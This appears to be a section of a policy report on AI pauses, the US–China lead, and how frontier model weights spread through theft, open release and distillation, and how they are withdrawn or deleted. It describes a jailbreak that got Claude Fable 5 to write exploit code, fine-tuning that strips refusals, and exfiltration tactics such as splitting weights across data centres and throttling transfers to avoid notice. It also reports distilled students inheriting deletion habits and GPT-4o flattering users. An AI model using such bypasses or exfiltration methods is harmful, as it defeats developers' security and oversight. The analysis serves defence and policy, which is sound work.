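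AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023) looked for historical cases in which an outside cause paused progress and rapid growth then returned it to the old trend. It examined several hundred graphs of progress, drawn from a database of 135 technologies and a set of 21 case studies, and found no good example.

The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and did not seriously resume until 1963. By then, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. After a jet-powered car first broke the record, speeds rose very quickly for two years, though they did not quite reach the pre-war trend. Even this case is weak, because so few people were trying to break the record. If the technology had been more valuable, people would probably have adopted jet engines sooner.

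The study suggests three reasons why overhang is rare. First, governments seldom lift a ban completely. American scientists suspended all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and adopted strict guidelines a year later, and the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974. Second, bans drive away investors and skilled workers, who may be slow to return. Third, when an industry stops, its suppliers lose a customer and improve their products more slowly.

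It is doubtful that the last reason applies to AI. A reader of AI Impacts objected that the bottleneck for AI may be computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models. Another commenter, on the LessWrong post, pointed out that companies would still want chips to run existing models. Demand for video games also funded better chips long before demand for language models did. The historical record is a good reason not to treat overhang as inevitable, but few of the technologies in it depended on an input with as many other buyers as chips have.

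A government could reduce the jump by raising the limit in steps when the pause ended. If it doubled the limit every four months, developers would have to wait almost 11 months to use the full 6.25-fold increase in chips. Enforcing the steps would require the same inspections as the pause, at a time when companies would be pressing hard to resume.

### The case for stopping early

A ban on new training doesn't take away the models people already use. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, current capabilities would support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, provided companies kept building data centres to run them. The B in the example is therefore only the extra benefit of the next model. If better use of existing models could deliver half of that benefit, B falls to 0.5, and the probability that a late stop works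 has to exceed 0.905 instead of 0.81. Bostrom would reply that existing models won't cure ageing, which accounts for most of the benefit he expects from AI.

Supporters of early action can also argue that a government that waits may lose its ability to inspect. A 30-day review is useful when a new generation of models takes many months to develop. If AI made research ten times faster, developers would make as much progress in those 30 days as they now make in ten months, and the reviewers would be reporting on an obsolete model. METR's November estimate for Anthropic suggests that research has already begun to speed up.

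This argument is stronger for some kinds of inspection than for others. Inspectors could use AI to read code and logs faster, although they would then depend on systems much like the ones they were inspecting. Chips and power stations would still take time to build, and inspectors could still count them. Automated research would most weaken rules about research methods or tested abilities, because it would keep changing both. Security features in chips would also take years to spread, so a government that orders them only after proof of danger is likely to get them too late.

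An early stop also seems easier to correct, because a government can allow training again but may never recover the weights of a model it shouldn't have allowed. However, the AI Impacts study gives evidence that governments rarely lift bans completely, with nuclear power as an example. Supporters of nuclear power hope that milder regulation could cut construction costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s, but they don't claim it would recover all the progress lost over the past sixty years. Bostrom fears that a brief moratorium on AI could similarly turn into a permanent ban. A law with a fixed end date would help, but the coalition that passed it could extend it.

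### How much lead there is to spend

Bostrom finds one kind of pause relatively attractive, in which a company that is ahead uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no regulator, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but it can't last longer than the lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei, paraphrases his estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. American companies are even closer to one another. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was postponing its next training run.

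A leader that slows down may not lose its lead as fast as these figures suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy proven American methods, and buy specialised training data more cheaply a few months later. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That alone should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks distillation closes about half of this gap, which fits Epoch AI's measured lag of roughly seven months.

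If the American companies gave up half of their compute, they would lose one of the four doublings in their 16-fold advantage, and their 13-month lead would shrink by about a quarter, to just under ten months. If distillation still closed half of that gap, the actual lead would be about five months. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

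Holding finished models back from release would sacrifice even less of the lead over Chinese companies, because they would have fewer new models to learn from. This favours Bostrom's late pause, as long as nobody steals the unreleased models. But delaying release does not by itself slow the growth of capabilities inside the company, so it does nothing about dangers that arise there.

These calculations assume steady progress. Ord notes that with steady progress, a company one year behind stays about a year behind, but that the first company to achieve rapid self-improvement could in effect move many years ahead. In that case, a few months' lead would be worth far more, and both countries would have a stronger reason to race.

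### Slow down, stop or carry on

Trump opposes slowing down at all. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video software company, objects instead that Amodei has written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. His worry about officials applies most strongly to case-by-case powers. A published compute limit leaves less to anyone's discretion, though somebody still has to set it.

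Amodei wants to slow down without stopping. The Indian Express quotes him as saying he believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment. He estimates the lead over China at six to 12 months, which is too short to provide that time on its own. He therefore needs China to slow down as well, either through an agreement or because it lacks chips. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying he wants the largest possible lead over autocracies to give democracies "breathing room".

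He sees some scope for agreement. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* presents his list of possible deals in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, a harder one would require tests before release, and one harder still would limit the speed of self-improvement. He considers a global pause unlikely.

The AI Futures Project would pause first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that getting risk very low requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and therefore probably an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks fail and China seems determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without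 losing, while trying to slow China down.

Lifland's group also modelled the steps that Amodei favours. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improved model, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version, if it applied throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. In the model, the six-week postponement of pretraining delays progress by only two or three days because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. All these numbers are medians from very wide ranges, but they suggest that delaying one training run slows progress by much less than the length of the delay.

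The weakest step in Lifland's plan is the response he hopes for from Beijing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to curb China's development. Beijing would find an actual halt more convincing than Amodei's essay, which also asked for tighter chip controls. But if the US lead is about seven months, the two governments would have roughly that long to agree on inspections of each other's data centres before the United States had to choose between resuming and falling behind.

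*OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want something less definite: flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI may become. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that slowing down is not enough. He compares AI development to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14-day rule. He writes, "You need to stop the car!" The comparison is persuasive if nobody can see the danger until it is too late, but Amodei thinks that tests, evaluators and research on current models provide some visibility.

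Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, asks at thezvi whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant country and company. He suspects Amodei would not. If he is right, Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how hard it is to build AI safely and how much people would lose by waiting, and a treaty with China would not settle that disagreement.

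## How finished weights spread

A late stop works only if it reaches every copy of the weights, and copying a model takes far less time than training one. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Copying it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second would take about 2.2 hours. The 29-day run on 100,000 H100s lasts more than 300 times as long.

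Running the copy doesn't take many chips either. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the weights, and two standard servers with 16 chips between them leave some memory for running the model. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone own a cluster of that size without registering it. Sixteen chips are enough for a small group to use the model and try to remove its safeguards, though not to serve millions of customers.

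A trained model's weights, or the abilities they store, can spread in three ways. Somebody can steal the weights, the developer can publish them, or a competitor can train its own model on the original model's answers.

### Theft

The usual standard for weight security comes from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer can keep out. A developer at level one can stop amateurs, and one at level two can stop professional criminals who haven't singled it out. Level three adds crime syndicates and insiders, and level four adds routine operations by the most capable states.

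*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at detailed requirements for level five, which it defines as security that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable hacking institutions. These institutions may be years ahead of publicly known methods. American developers don't appear to have reached this level, since the Institute for Progress (IFP) has published a proposal by members of the RAND team for a national sprint towards it.

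Anthropic intended the third-level protections it adopted in May 2025 to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. In early April 2026, it began moving many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy. It later explained in a post, quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks*, that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". Its Mythos model had become a target for well-resourced attackers, which might include states, and the company was using too many AI agents to monitor with its older methods. Anthropic fixed 18,000 security issues before its postponed training run, which suggests how much work had remained, although it isn't clear how many of those issues could have led a thief to the weights.

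Where a company keeps its weights matters a great deal. *Security*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published, notes that developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, but will probably confine them to data centres. A data centre can limit how fast data leaves it. Answers to customers are short and the weights are enormous, so a limit that customers never notice can slow a thief considerably:

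| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 125 megabytes per second (1 gigabit) | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabytes per second | 28 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days |

Thieves can shorten these times. Rounding each weight to half a byte halves the amount of data, usually at some loss of quality. If ten data centres hold the same weights, a thief with access to all ten can take a different tenth from each. A busy service also needs a high limit on outgoing data. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a site that writes a million tokens a second sends out 4 megabytes a second. A thief using all of that capacity would have the weights in about three days, but customers would stop getting answers. Using only 1% of it to avoid notice would take 290 days. Limits on outgoing data don't stop an employee from carrying the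 weights out on a hard drive.

It also doesn't protect the knowledge of how to build such a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that, unlike weights, which sit in a single file, training methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation. The report identifies 44 ways of stealing them. But somebody who steals a training method, unlike somebody who steals the weights, still needs the chips and the time for a training run, so a compute limit can still stop them.

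### Open release

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same weights they would otherwise have to steal, and the developer can't take them back. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access, without intending a public release. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another. Meta had some links taken down, but this didn't remove the copies people already had.

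Today, companies publish much stronger models on purpose. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that most Chinese developers let anyone download their best models and build on them for free. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 were among the strongest open-weight models in September 2026. 80,000 Hours also reports that China is expected to have a model as good as Mythos within months. If its maker publishes the weights, anyone with suitable chips will be able to use the kind of hacking ability that led Anthropic to hold Mythos back.

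The arguments for open release are nevertheless strong. Few researchers can afford to train a capable model, and they need the weights to examine how one works internally or test the effects of modifying it. Open release also spreads power beyond a few companies. When the American government made Anthropic halt access to two models in June 2026, customers could do nothing about it, whereas users who had downloaded an open-weight model would have kept it. Regulators worry that released weights can't be recalled, but this also protects users from arbitrary decisions by governments and companies.

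Supporters can also argue that one more open-weight model adds little danger if people can already download something equally capable. This is persuasive for a model less capable than the best open one, but it doesn't apply to the first open-weight model with a dangerous ability. A developer could sell access to that model first and publish the weights once defenders had prepared or comparable weights were public. Outside researchers would have to wait, but the weights would not be irreversibly released before anyone understood the risk.

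### Safeguards that survive modification

A company that keeps its weights private can screen what users ask and what the model answers. People who download the weights can run the model without this screening. They can also fine-tune it to undo any training that taught it to refuse dangerous requests. According to *Deep Ignorance*, attackers can consistently overcome the existing safeguards within a few hundred training steps (each step adjusts the weights once). Fine-tuning usually hides an ability without removing it, so a little more brings it back.

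*Deep Ignorance*, a paper from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, describes an attempt to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons.

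The filter worked in two stages. The team used a language model to draw up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Any training document with at least two of these terms counted as suspect. These made up 8.42% of documents in the main pretraining data. The team could then use a small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, to identify and keep the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every suspect document. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

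The team measured the effect with harmless multiple-choice biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also ran a harder test in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, and the team saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

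The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that the filter had removed. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, so a small group could afford it. The filtered models resisted it more than ten times as well as models protected only after pretraining. The main competing safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous topics. It failed quickly even when the team fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

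The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information supplied in its prompt. When the team put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, filtered models answered the biology questions well. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a passage with the answer. An attacker who can find the right passage may not need the model, so this weakness matters less for information that is easy to find. It is more serious if the model can combine many passages into a plan that the attacker couldn't have made alone.

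The experiment also used models far smaller than frontier models, and the team didn't try to make them competitive even for their size. The attack used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, so an attacker with much more data and compute might still teach the model what the filter had removed. The questions tested factual knowledge, not whether a model could help somebody make a weapon. Filtering will probably also work better for some dangers than others. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful model, but hacking draws on the same programming knowledge that customers pay for.

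The team also tried adding documents with false information about biological threats. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models still learned to recognise the subject from the false documents.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is cheap, but a developer has to decide to do it before pretraining. A developer who finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model can either add a safeguard that further fine-tuning may undo or pay to repeat the whole training run. A company that keeps its weights private could also filter, and give only trusted users a database of the removed material. Legitimate biologists would then keep most of the benefit of that material, and a thief who took only the weights would get a less dangerous model.

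### Distillation

Distillation lets a competitor acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. It trains a new model, called the student, on the outputs of the original, called the teacher. Originally, the student learned to match the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, companies that sell access to their models don't reveal those probabilities. Competitors therefore train on the teacher's written answers, a common way of improving models throughout the industry.

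In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude in breach of its terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' prompts with those of ordinary customers.

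The companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at programming, using tools and reasoning. DeepSeek, for example, asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which gave DeepSeek examples for training a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A regulator who waits to see a release's effects may therefore have only a day before competitors start learning from the model.

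OpenAI reported a similar campaign on 30 September. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, it involved more than 15,000 users, and OpenAI linked a core group of them to Moonshot. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

The American government went further than the companies in September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their development. However, the advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. This error is a reason to treat the agencies' stronger claims with caution,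 though it doesn't disprove the campaigns.

#### How much the student learns

Anthropic can't say precisely how much its competitors gained. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000. For comparison, the fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open model, had about 20 billion. Interconnects concludes that this much data could noticeably improve a model's post-training but probably wasn't crucial, and that DeepSeek's share was negligible.

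At four bytes per token, the data MiniMax and Moonshot collected amounts to 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes, about the size of the trillion-parameter model's weights. A thief with those weights would have the whole model, whereas MiniMax and Moonshot had only examples of what Claude could do and still had to train their own models. They also had to work out how to use the examples, since training on a particular model's answers sometimes makes another model worse. Limits on outgoing data don't help against distillation, because the answers are the product the developer sells.

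Reinforcement learning further limits what distillation can do. At this stage, a model has to learn from its own attempts at a task, and producing those attempts takes most of the computing. A competitor can copy the tasks or use the teacher to grade the attempts, but it can't substitute the teacher's attempts for the model's own. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, likewise reports that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Distillation can preserve selected skills in smaller models that cost less to run.

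Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* describes distillation as a shortcut to post-training data, especially examples of reasoning. This account is more plausible than the agencies' view that distillation is the core of these companies' work. It also fits the Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation closes about half the gap that America's chip advantage would otherwise create. A limit on training compute would therefore still slow companies that distil, but by less than one would expect from their chips alone.

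#### Attempts to stop it

On 12 October, Anthropic said that new safeguards around Claude's reasoning had cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99%, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Both figures come from the company, which can count only the campaigns it detects.

Better defences at one company may also send distillers to another. According to IBTimes UK, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models, and sources attributed the move to Anthropic's restrictions. Nobody has published technical evidence for this. Competitors can also bypass the developer by buying logs of other people's conversations with its models. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026)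 considers this harder to stop than direct attacks.

The three agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing why. It is also hard to tell how well such defences work. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes the field as being at an early stage and measures an attacker by how many queries it can make and how many different prompts it has. The interface also matters, because some services let the user write the beginning of the model's answer, which gives an attacker more control over the rest.

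Governments have fewer ways to act against distillation than against theft. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, although it may breach a company's terms or, in some cases, amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that it was a standard technique and made no firm commitment to act. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions that month. According to Interconnects, fully blocking distillation is almost impossible while companies sell access to their best models, and restricting chips would have far more effect.

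Distillation can also produce a less safe model. A student trained to program as well as its teacher won't necessarily learn the teacher's refusals, and it may pick up bad habits. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), researchers trained students on the outputs of agents prone to deleting things. Among students with 8 billion parameters and teachers of the same size, the deletion rate averaged 35.5%, against a baseline of 1.2%. It ranged from about 9% to 60% between repeated training runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Among students with 32 billion parameters, the rate was 22.8%, against a baseline of 6.6%. The researchers call the transfer subliminal because the training examples need not show the habit openly.

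Distillation followed by open release can make some of a private model's abilities permanently available. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. If they are right, ending all access to Fable 5 would prevent further distillation, but Kimi K3 would keep what it had already learned.

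## Withdrawing and deleting a model

While only the developer and its cloud hosts hold a model's weights, the developer can undo much of a release without finding copies held by others. The table lists its five options from weakest to strongest.

| Step | What it undoes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict some functions | Answers to certain kinds of request | The ability itself, behind a filter |
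| Return users to an older version | Public use of the newer model | The newer weights, ready for use |
| End access | All use by customers | Answers they already have; use inside the company |
| Stop internal use | The model's help with research, and harm from agents running in the company | Weights that somebody could steal or restart |
| Delete the weights, checkpoints and backups | Anyone's ability to run the developer's copies | Data, code, know-how, and later models that learned from its outputs |

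The developer can reverse every step except deletion, often within days. The milder steps therefore require little commitment, but the developer can also restore a withdrawn model as soon as the pressure on the company eases.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

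At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even a foreign employee of Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic announced the same day that it was removing access for everybody in order to comply, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

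The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers regained access the next day. The model hadn't changed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A restriction on one function had therefore replaced the complete withdrawal.

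The new filter made the model less useful. Anthropic admitted that the filter would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. BridgeMind, a benchmarking group, claimed that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, although IBTimes UK's *Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid* notes that nobody has independently verified this. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about ways around its safeguards. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after the company made these commitments, so it is hard to say how much the filter contributed to that decision.

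The suspension also may not have removed much danger. Anthropic found that eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration exploit. If so, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the test. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging such bypasses. It would rate each bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. This would help a regulator decide when a filter is enough and when to end access altogether.

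The legal basis for the suspension was weak. Commerce treated remote access to a model as an export, but Mayer Brown points to three Commerce advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that took the opposite view of cloud software. Inside the United States, export rules restrict the "release" of technology to foreign nationals. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is hardly a release, since the user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. The government could reply that access makes distillation possible. But the same rules exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

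Anthropic objected to the "recalling" of a product over one narrow bypass, but also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process. The episode supports both points, because the government could get a model withdrawn within hours, but it used a letter that didn't explain its concern in detail and a law that may not have applied.

The suspension also could not undo three days of public use of Fable 5. Customers kept every answer they had received, and MiniMax's quick switch to an earlier Claude release suggests that three days was long enough for a competitor to start copying.

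### Users who want a model back

Users' objections can lead a developer to reverse a model's withdrawal, as happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI retired this older model, to which many people had become attached, when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. Häggström recalls in *On model weight preservation* that a public outcry quickly led the company to bring it back as a "legacy model". He thinks the attachment was misguided because GPT-4o flattered its users and risked reinforcing their prejudices.

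OpenAI could restore GPT-4o quickly because it had kept the weights. But it had retired the model to make way for a newer product, not in response to an emergency, so bringing it back had little obvious downside. A company that withdrew a model after finding a serious danger would have a better reason to refuse customers who wanted it back. It would also face more pressure to restore the model if businesses had built it into their products. Shelving a model before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, avoids this problem because no customers depend on it yet.

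A company can retire a model without ending access to it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (Anthropic, 2026). When a company announces a retirement, a regulator should therefore ask who can still use the model.

### Stopping internal use

Employees can still use a model after it is withdrawn from the public. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but didn't affect American citizens or lawful residents at the company. On 26 June, Lutnick let the foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, four days before he lifted the controls on Fable 5. The European Commission's power of recall has a similar gap because it covers only the European market.

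Internal use can be more dangerous than public use. The attack on Hugging Face involved no customers, and a model can help build its successor without ever going on sale. Stopping internal use prevents further harm of both kinds, but the company keeps whatever code and research the model has already produced. Stopping internal use is also harder to verify than a public withdrawal, which customers notice at once. Only employees, embedded evaluators or monitors on the chips could confirm that a company had stopped using a model itself. Even after it stopped, the weights could still be stolen.

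### Orders to destroy models

American authorities have required companies to destroy models, but the main cases concern unlawfully obtained data rather than dangerous abilities. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had gathered through a Facebook app, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*.

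The order against Everalbum, maker of the photo app Ever, is the clearest example. The FTC alleged that the company switched on face recognition for most users without their consent and kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. In the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, the company agreed to destroy, within 90 days, all models and algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" from the biometric information of Ever's users.

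A 2022 settlement with WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo used the same formula. According to the Justice Department, the companies had marketed a weight-management service to children as young as eight and illegally collected their data. The companies paid $1.5 million and had 90 days to destroy any models built from the children's data, as *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Childrens Personal Information* (2022) reports.

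The FTC relied mostly on what the companies told it. Everalbum, later renamed Paravision, had to confirm the destruction in a statement under penalty of perjury and file a sworn compliance report after a year. It also had to create certain records for ten years and produce them within ten days of a request. FTC staff could interview employees who agreed to talk, and could pose as customers, but the order didn't require an engineer to inspect the company's storage. The FTC later promised to publish the compliance report, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. Publication lets outsiders look for inconsistencies, although the report is still the company's own account.

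These methods may be adequate for a small company that has little to gain from lying. Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption* gives the penalty for misrepresenting data practices as $43,280 per violation. Even the fines for many violations would be small compared with the $100 million or more it can cost to train a frontier model. The risk of a perjury charge is a stronger deterrent because it falls on the person who signs.

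Deletion can also come very late. Clarifai, a face-recognition company, received about three million photos from the dating site OkCupid in 2014, without the users' knowledge. In April 2026, 12 years later, it certified to the FTC that it had deleted them, and it says it has also deleted the models it trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of any wrongdoing.

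The phrase "in whole or in part" could in principle cover a frontier model trained on a small amount of unlawful data. But Everalbum and WW both agreed to their orders, so the cases don't show that the FTC could force a company to destroy a model if the company contested the order. The cases also give the FTC no power over a dangerous model trained on lawful data.

### Proving that the weights are gone

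For a single device, engineers can provide better evidence of deletion than a sworn statement. An inspector disconnects the device from every network and fills its storage with random data. The device must then return a hash of everything it holds combined with a new random number, which prevents it from computing the answer in advance. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that has kept all of it has no room left for the weights. Filling a 30-terabyte drive at 1 gigabyte per second takes a little over eight hours. The inspector must know the drive's true capacity, because many drives have spare space that users can't see. Shredding the drive is simpler if nobody needs it again.

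No matter how many devices an inspector checks this way, there may be another copy elsewhere. If a large service runs the trillion-parameter model from the last section on 16,000 chips, with 16 chips per copy, the chips hold 1,000 copies in memory. Those disappear when the power goes off, but the copies in permanent storage remain. They include the final weights, dozens of checkpoints, backups, compressed versions and fine-tuned variants, and may be spread over several cloud companies.

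Suppose there are 100 stored copies and the staff have a 99% chance of erasing each one. If the failures are independent, the chance that no copy survives is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Encryption leaves much less to delete. If the developer has stored the weights only in encrypted form, it can make every copy useless by destroying the key. With three copies of the key and the same 99% reliability, the chance of destroying them all rises to 97%. This works only if nobody has saved an unencrypted copy, so the developer has to encrypt from the first checkpoint.

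A developer can use the same idea to control copies at its cloud hosts. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the security company OPAQUE. The weights stay encrypted until the host's hardware proves that it meets conditions the developer has approved, and a separate service then releases the key. The developer can later withdraw access by refusing to issue new keys, but this doesn't erase a key that somebody has already extracted from a chip, and OPAQUE acknowledges that researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on such hardware. The standard is still a preview, and its public tests check the software's logic but don't verify a real AI chip.

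An inventory of a model's copies helps inspectors find ones they wouldn't otherwise look for. The developer would list every stored copy from the first checkpoint onwards, with its hash, its location and the people who could read it. An auditor could then compare the list with records that the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud company's bills for storage or its logs of large transfers. A transfer of 1 terabyte with no matching entry would need an explanation. Inventories are most reliable if the developer starts them before anyone is considering deletion, because the developer then has less reason to leave copies out.

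Random checks are much less useful for finding a hidden copy of a model's weights than for finding training runs, where about 300 inspections can be enough. A copy fits on a single drive, and if a company has 10,000 drives, checking 300 of them has only a 3% chance of finding it. The auditor would have to check 9,500 drives for a 95% chance, and would still miss a drive kept in an employee's house. Audits can make a hidden copy less likely and riskier to keep, but they can't rule one out.

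### How soon a deleted model could return

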